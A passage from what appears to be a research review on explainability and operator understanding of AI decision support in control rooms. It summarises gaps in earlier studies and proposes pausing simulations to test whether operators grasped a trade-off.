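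Earlier research on control rooms has the same gap. Mancuso and colleagues examined 25 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, of situation awareness, trust or explainability in AI-based decision support. Only seven addressed explainability, and two of those asked people to rate how explainable the system was. Eleven studies assessed their systems in a user-centred way.

None of the studies of professionals described here tested a conversational assistant in a working control room or measured whether participants understood a trade-off. GridOptions was in a control room but can't answer questions, and the studies of clinical chatbots didn't involve real patients.

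Researchers on a project with realistic simulators could fill much of this gap by changing the questions they ask when they pause the task. After an operator accepts B, they would freeze the simulation and ask questions like those in the comprehension test described earlier, first with the screens blank and then with the assistant available. The first set of answers would show what the operator had in mind when deciding. The second would show whether the operator could find the €760,000 when needed, and how long it took.
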